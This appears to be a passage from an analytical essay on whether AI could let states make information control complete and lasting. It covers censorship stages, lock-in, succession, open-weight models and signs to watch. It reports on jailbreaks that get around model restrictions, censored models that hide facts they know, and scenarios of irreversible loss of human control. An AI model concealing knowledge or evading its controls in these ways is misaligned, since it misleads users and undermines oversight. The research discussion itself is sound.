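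Blocking a whole assistant would be more like blocking Instagram. If Russia blocked ChatGPT overnight, people who used it every day for work or study would have a strong reason to get a VPN, and could then open every other blocked site. The effect would probably be weaker in China, where most people have never depended on a foreign chatbot and can choose among several good domestic ones. A government that learned from the Instagram block could make the foreign service slower and less reliable for a year before cutting it off. These are predictions from Hobbs and Roberts's three conditions, and nobody has yet tested them on AI.

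An assistant without political restrictions might even raise demand for other sources. The students' roommates could not ask about events they had never heard of, but a chatbot can mention such events while answering other questions. For example, someone who asks about the history of Tiananmen Square could learn about the 1989 crackdown. An assistant under state control would leave the crackdown out, and people who used it mainly for homework and recipes would pick up the official account incidentally, much as readers of Russian celebrity gossip did.

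Researchers don't know how these effects add up over many years, even for older media. Talgatova's May 2026 review finds no definitive answer on how information control affects public opinion, the people who produce information or the stability of regimes in the long term. It also remains unclear why some people resist official accounts better than others, and how outside sources break through.

Researchers could answer part of the question about AI by adapting Chen and Yang's design. They could randomly assign students a foreign or a domestic assistant, encourage some in each group to ask it about current events, and record whether the students later read or paid for other sources. Eighteen months would be long enough to see whether demand for those sources rises or falls, but not to see what happens to people who have used a state-approved assistant since primary school.

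## Arguments over whether AI could make information control complete and lasting

No government has had advanced AI for even one generation, so nobody can yet know from data whether it could help a state keep its people misinformed for a lifetime or longer. The dispute rests instead on history and on guesses about what AI will be able to do. Control would be complete if hardly anyone could learn or pass on what the state withholds, and lasting if it outlived the people who built it. North Korea's rulers have kept their country among the most closed in the world since 1948, through two transfers of power from father to son, with little or no help from AI. It is less clear whether AI would let a government do the same in a large, rich country whose citizens trade, study and travel abroad.

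### Enforcers who might refuse

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the police and armed units waiting for them did not shoot. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments have to take some account of people because they cannot function without citizens' work and taxes. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police, and they can question or refuse an order. Information control has also needed censors, teachers and informers, who each learn something about what the state is hiding.

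If a censorship office employs 500 people and each has a 1% chance of leaking its instructions in a given year, the chance that at least one person leaks them is over 99%. If software lets the office manage with 20 people, the chance falls to 18%. The GoLaxy files seem to have become public through such a leak.

The calculation assumes that people decide independently, though one person's refusal often encourages others to refuse. Copies of an AI model are much more alike than people are. If the model follows the ruler's orders, the ruler can rely on every copy to do so, but the copies also share any flaws. Someone who finds a wording that gets a forbidden answer from one copy can share it with everyone who uses the others.

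Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to government revenue. Governments funded by oil depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. If AI did most of the work in an economy, any government that taxed AI profits would be in a similar position. They describe a gradual loss of human influence that could happen without anyone planning it, and in which politicians may lose control along with everyone else. They write that this loss could become effectively irreversible and that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

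So far AI has reduced the number of enforcers a state needs without eliminating the need for them. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of mass surveillance, which it notes is not confined to authoritarian states. But Chinese companies still advertise for censors. Cutting a censorship staff from 500 to 20 is probably easier than cutting it from 20 to none, because the last 20 handle the cases that software cannot, such as a breaking scandal. Those who remain also become more powerful, since a few engineers who can change every chatbot answer in a country could help a coup in a way that 500 clerks could not.

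*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues, by contrast, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long term. It says "machine loyalty" is not loyalty, because AI lacks the feelings that make people act on principle or fear punishment. This objection seems weak, since a ruler doesn't need loyalty if the software obeys, but software can also fail to obey. Ball and Hackemann recount that Grok praised Hitler after a change to its hidden instructions told it to be more "politically incorrect".

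*Algorithmic A-Legality* also predicts that AI will make many citizens redundant and disaffected. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to replace workers, but conclude that people will lose their leverage, because a strike cannot hurt a government that does not need their labour. Both could be right at different times. If AI replaced factory workers before it replaced the police, a ruler would have to control millions of angry people using human officers who might sympathise with them. Replacing the police first would be much safer for the ruler.

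In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. In their scenario, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening, form movements and fight over it, perhaps well before the most advanced systems arrive. This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of smooth decline in an open society, but it is less reassuring about a state that already controls information, because people can oppose a change only if they know about it.

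### Rulers die, and software can be copied

In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter for a 2008 book on global catastrophes, the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or were just unlucky. In extracts posted on Econlib in 2005, he pointed out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China relaxed after Mao. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat.

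Caplan concludes that a totalitarian regime's survival depends mainly on succession. A regime that competes with freer countries has to let its future leaders learn from those countries, or it will fall behind. Those leaders then see how other people live and may lose faith in the system. Caplan therefore worries most about technology that solves the problem of succession, and about world government, which would leave no freer country to learn from.

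Small changes in the risk at each handover of power matter a great deal over long periods. Suppose each leader rules for 20 years, and each handover has a 10% chance of ending the system. The system has a 59% chance of surviving five handovers, or a century, and a 0.5% chance of surviving fifty, or a thousand years. If AI cut the risk at each handover to 1%, those chances would rise to 95% and 61%. Nobody knows the real risks, and this calculation leaves out wars and revolts between handovers.

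Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do any mental work a person can. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals exactly, and to build institutions that pursue those goals for millions of years and plausibly trillions. Software does not age, and a computer can compare many copies of a file and repair any that have changed. They do not predict that anyone will do this. Preserving goals this way would also require developers to be able to give AI the goals they choose, and an institution strong enough that no outside power could destroy it.

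Even people who take lock-in seriously have been tentative about it. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky calls his main treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy" and says it lacked an in-depth technical report. The 2022 paper partly fills that gap, but arguing that lock-in is feasible doesn't establish how likely it is. In a passage he quotes on Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for another thousand, and he admits that this involves guesswork. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a figure below 1%, based on what it calls a "highly simplified calculation". The two figures may not measure the same thing, and neither should carry much weight.

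A loyal AI system would also leave part of the succession problem unsolved. Suppose a ruler trains the national chatbot to protect "the leadership", then dies, and two deputies each claim the office. The chatbot's instructions don't specify which deputy it should support. Whoever wins can retrain it, just as Stalin's successors could rewrite what schools taught about him. The old ruler could prevent this only by locking the successors out of the system, which would mean handing power to the AI, and few deputies would want to help with that.

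According to 80,000 Hours, totalitarian states have usually fallen because of war, resistance or failed successions. AI might help a ruler prevent resistance and failed successions, but a state with foreign rivals could still lose a war. Claims that control could last thousands of years therefore depend on something like world government or a permanent military stalemate. Neither is needed for control to last sixty years, which is most of a citizen's life.

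### When one assistant answers most questions

An AI system could restrict what people know more tightly than censors ever did if people got almost all their information through it. Someone who gets news, homework help, medical advice and translations from the same assistant has no second source unless they look for one.

AI has not yet made information control complete, since very few people rely on it as their main source even for news. China has many approved AI services, but they all work under the same political limits, so users have less choice than the number of services implies. Ball and Hackemann warn that such control could also extend across borders, because a handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, make the leading models. To save money, a company that wants to sell in a large country with strict rules may apply those rules to all its users.

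The argument continues that people who have never encountered an alternative cannot ask for one. The Beijing experiment partly supports this, since students could not ask their roommates about events they had never heard of. But people can compare official claims with their own lives, which makes complete control over history more plausible than complete control over the present. A state could hide a massacre in a distant province from most citizens for decades, but shoppers would still see that the shops were empty.

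AI could also help an official account persist without further government orders. Kulveit and colleagues describe "Sydney", an emotional and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and later models learned from those pages. A few lines of text could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. An official history could spread in the same way. If a national chatbot left out a famine, pupils could use it to write essays, teachers could use it to write textbooks, and developers could train the next chatbot on both. After a few rounds, the famine would be left out without anyone having to order it.

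That loop depends on keeping out other text, which is easier in a language that few people abroad write in. Kulveit and colleagues add that harmful ideas used to be limited because communities that followed them would eventually fail. They fear that AI could keep spreading such ideas even without healthy human communities. This is more speculative than the Sydney case, which did little harm, and companies now usually train their models to avoid that behavior.

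### The censor's toolkit

A state can use AI to control information only if the AI reliably follows its wishes. Safety researchers are working on this problem, which they call alignment, or making AI systems behave in line with people's intentions and values. Ball and Hackemann argue in their 2026 position paper that alignment methods work for whoever chooses the intentions. A method that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from explaining the 1989 crackdown on protesters in Beijing. If researchers find a way to stop users from tricking a model into answering, it works for both subjects.

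The paper compares what a censor would need at each stage:

| Stage | What a censor needs | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Access to the whole training process and very large computing resources | Fundamental, because the model never learns the material |
| Post-training | Access to the model's weights and moderate to high computing resources | Persistent, though others may be able to train it away |
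| Hidden instructions and filters | Access to the running service and little computing power | Superficial, but a company can change it at once |

Ball and Hackemann argue that governments already use the middle stage. They cite a report that China's regulator expects developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of those prompts reportedly concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Both numbers are far above the minimums in the published standard, which is consistent with NetEase's advice that officials often demand more than the standard requires.

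Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop. They mention suicides linked to badly aligned chatbots and the help that criminals could get from a model with no safeguards. They also discuss a libertarian view, which goes further than theirs, that jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) are a kind of "freedom insurance", much as VPNs are for people behind a firewall. However, the same jailbreak may work for both a dissident and a poisoner.

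One reply to the paper is that alignment methods can also undo censorship. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Cywiński (2026) studied Chinese open-weight models that often gave false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. The models occasionally answered correctly, which shows that they had learned the facts. Training them on general examples of honesty was one of the most reliable ways to make their answers more truthful. The models could also identify many of their own false answers when asked to judge them.

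Retraining a censored model to recover suppressed facts helps people who have the model's weights and know how to retrain it. A user of an official phone app cannot do this. Retraining also works only if the facts are still in the model, so a state worried about this could filter the training data more thoroughly, at a much higher cost.

Another reply is that the danger comes from whoever sets a model's aims, and from secrecy about those aims. Anthropic addresses the worry that AI could replace human enforcers in the document it uses to train Claude. It wants the model to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic makes the request. Its examples of illegitimate conduct include undermining citizens' ability to get accurate information. When judging legitimacy, the model should consider whether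 those in power used a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can check them, and whether they are acting openly.

If the training works, a model could refuse an order as a conscientious soldier would. But a statement of aims is weak evidence of how a model behaves under pressure, and a government that dislikes such refusals can train a different model. The strictest rules in the document also limit only what Claude does and do not tell it to stop others.

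Publishing an AI's aims at least lets people argue about them. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) notes that the company's document covers access to information and political freedom but never mentions "human rights", whereas the 2023 version referred to the UN's Universal Declaration. Lawfare asks where a company gets the authority to write something it calls a constitution, since a real one limits rulers to protect the people they rule. Chinese citizens can read their government's AI standard but have no court or election through which to change it. Publishing the aims therefore helps much more where people can also reject them.

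### Ways out, and how a state could close them

Most arguments that information control cannot be complete point to some way people could still learn the truth. These arguments are easiest to judge by asking whether they hold in a hard case, where the state controls the country's networks, the devices people use and the computing power that AI needs.

A capable model might infer facts that its makers withheld. China's census tables show unusually few people born around 1960, and a model trained on some demography might infer a famine from them even if no document mentioned one. Cywiński's results only partly support this, because those models had learned the facts and then learned to hide them. The imagined state could also leave the model's reasoning alone and filter its answers. The model would then still contain the information removed from its answers, which is a risk if anyone copies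 the weights.

Heavy control may also make AI less useful, which already worries Chinese officials. The state could respond by giving engineers and senior officials an unrestricted model and everyone else a restricted one. That would preserve most of the economic benefit, but it would recreate Caplan's dilemma, since the people with the best access would include the next generation of leaders. More precise filters would also reduce the loss of usefulness. For example, a service that no longer had to block every mention of the president's name would annoy fewer people while censoring them just as well.

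Open-weight models are a more practical way around these controls. A VPN needs a working connection, while a model on a laptop works offline, sends no questions to a company, and can be copied any number of times and shared on a memory stick. *Algorithmic A-Legality* argues more generally that the technology moves too easily for old borders to contain it. But a downloaded model has no information about events after its training, such as last week's protest, and a model from a company under political restrictions may carry some of those restrictions.

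A state could limit which AI models people run by allowing only approved software on phones and restricting the sale of fast chips. China blocked Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, in 2023, according to Ball and Hackemann. Small models can run on ordinary laptops, so full enforcement would mean inspecting people's computers, much as earlier regimes searched homes for banned books. Judging by the Beijing students, most people would probably not bother with a forbidden model. Such a model might prove useful only in a crisis, when a few copies that had sat unused for years could answer questions for whole neighbourhoods.

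Open-weight models also help governments, as they helped the Chinese police operation that OpenAI described. A poorer autocracy could build its national chatbot on a free model instead of training its own. But few governments can make advanced chips, so most would depend on foreign suppliers for part of the system. That makes complete control harder and may give the supplier's government some influence over the system.

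Rival elites, like the ruler, need accurate information. A general cannot plan a war from false reports, and a minister who knows about a rival's failures may want others to hear of them. In February 1956 Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin's crimes at a closed session of the Soviet party congress, and American newspapers had the text by June. Such splits within the elite are a strong reason to doubt that everyone in a country would come to believe the official account, but a weaker reason to expect the public to learn the truth, since a ruler with good surveillance can watch the elite most closely.

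AI can help citizens as well as censors. It can translate a foreign newspaper into Turkmen, find a contradiction in 500 pages of official reports, or sort thousands of phone videos by place and time to show what happened at a protest. These uses work well if people can choose their tools. In our imagined state, however, the only legal translation tool could leave out a paragraph, and officials could dismiss a real video as an AI fake. Citizens could still rely on what they saw, remembered and told one another. Under earlier dictatorships, this was enough to keep doubts alive, though often for decades without bringing about change.

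### Signs to watch

Some of these premises will become easier to test as governments and citizens use AI more. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence directly, for example by measuring the share of widely read material that people create. The table lists other signs relevant to information control.

| What to watch | Would favour the view that control can last | Would favour the view that it cannot |
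|---|---|---|
| Where people get information | Most of it comes through one approved assistant, or several under the same limits | People regularly use sources under different governments and owners |
| Running one's own model | The law requires a licence, or devices block unapproved models | Anyone may download, alter and share a model |
| Human enforcers | The state cuts censors and police monitors without losing control | It keeps hiring them for difficult cases |
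| Versions for officials and the public | A small elite has accurate AI and does not leak what it learns | Unrestricted models or their answers keep reaching the public |
| AI that refuses orders | Governments ban such refusals or train them away | Models refuse in outside tests, and companies keep this protection under pressure |
| Hidden disasters | Years pass before the public learns of them | News spreads in days, and officials have to respond |
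| Changes of leader | A new ruler inherits the system and keeps its limits | A new ruler relaxes them, or rivals expose one another |

Several of these signs are ambiguous on their own. A government might dismiss censors because software does their work, or because people have become too frightened to post anything. A hidden disaster can't be counted until it comes out. The legal right to run one's own model is among the easiest signs to track, since governments usually publish their laws. The share of information that passes through a single assistant is harder to measure, because the best figures are in the logs of the company that runs it.
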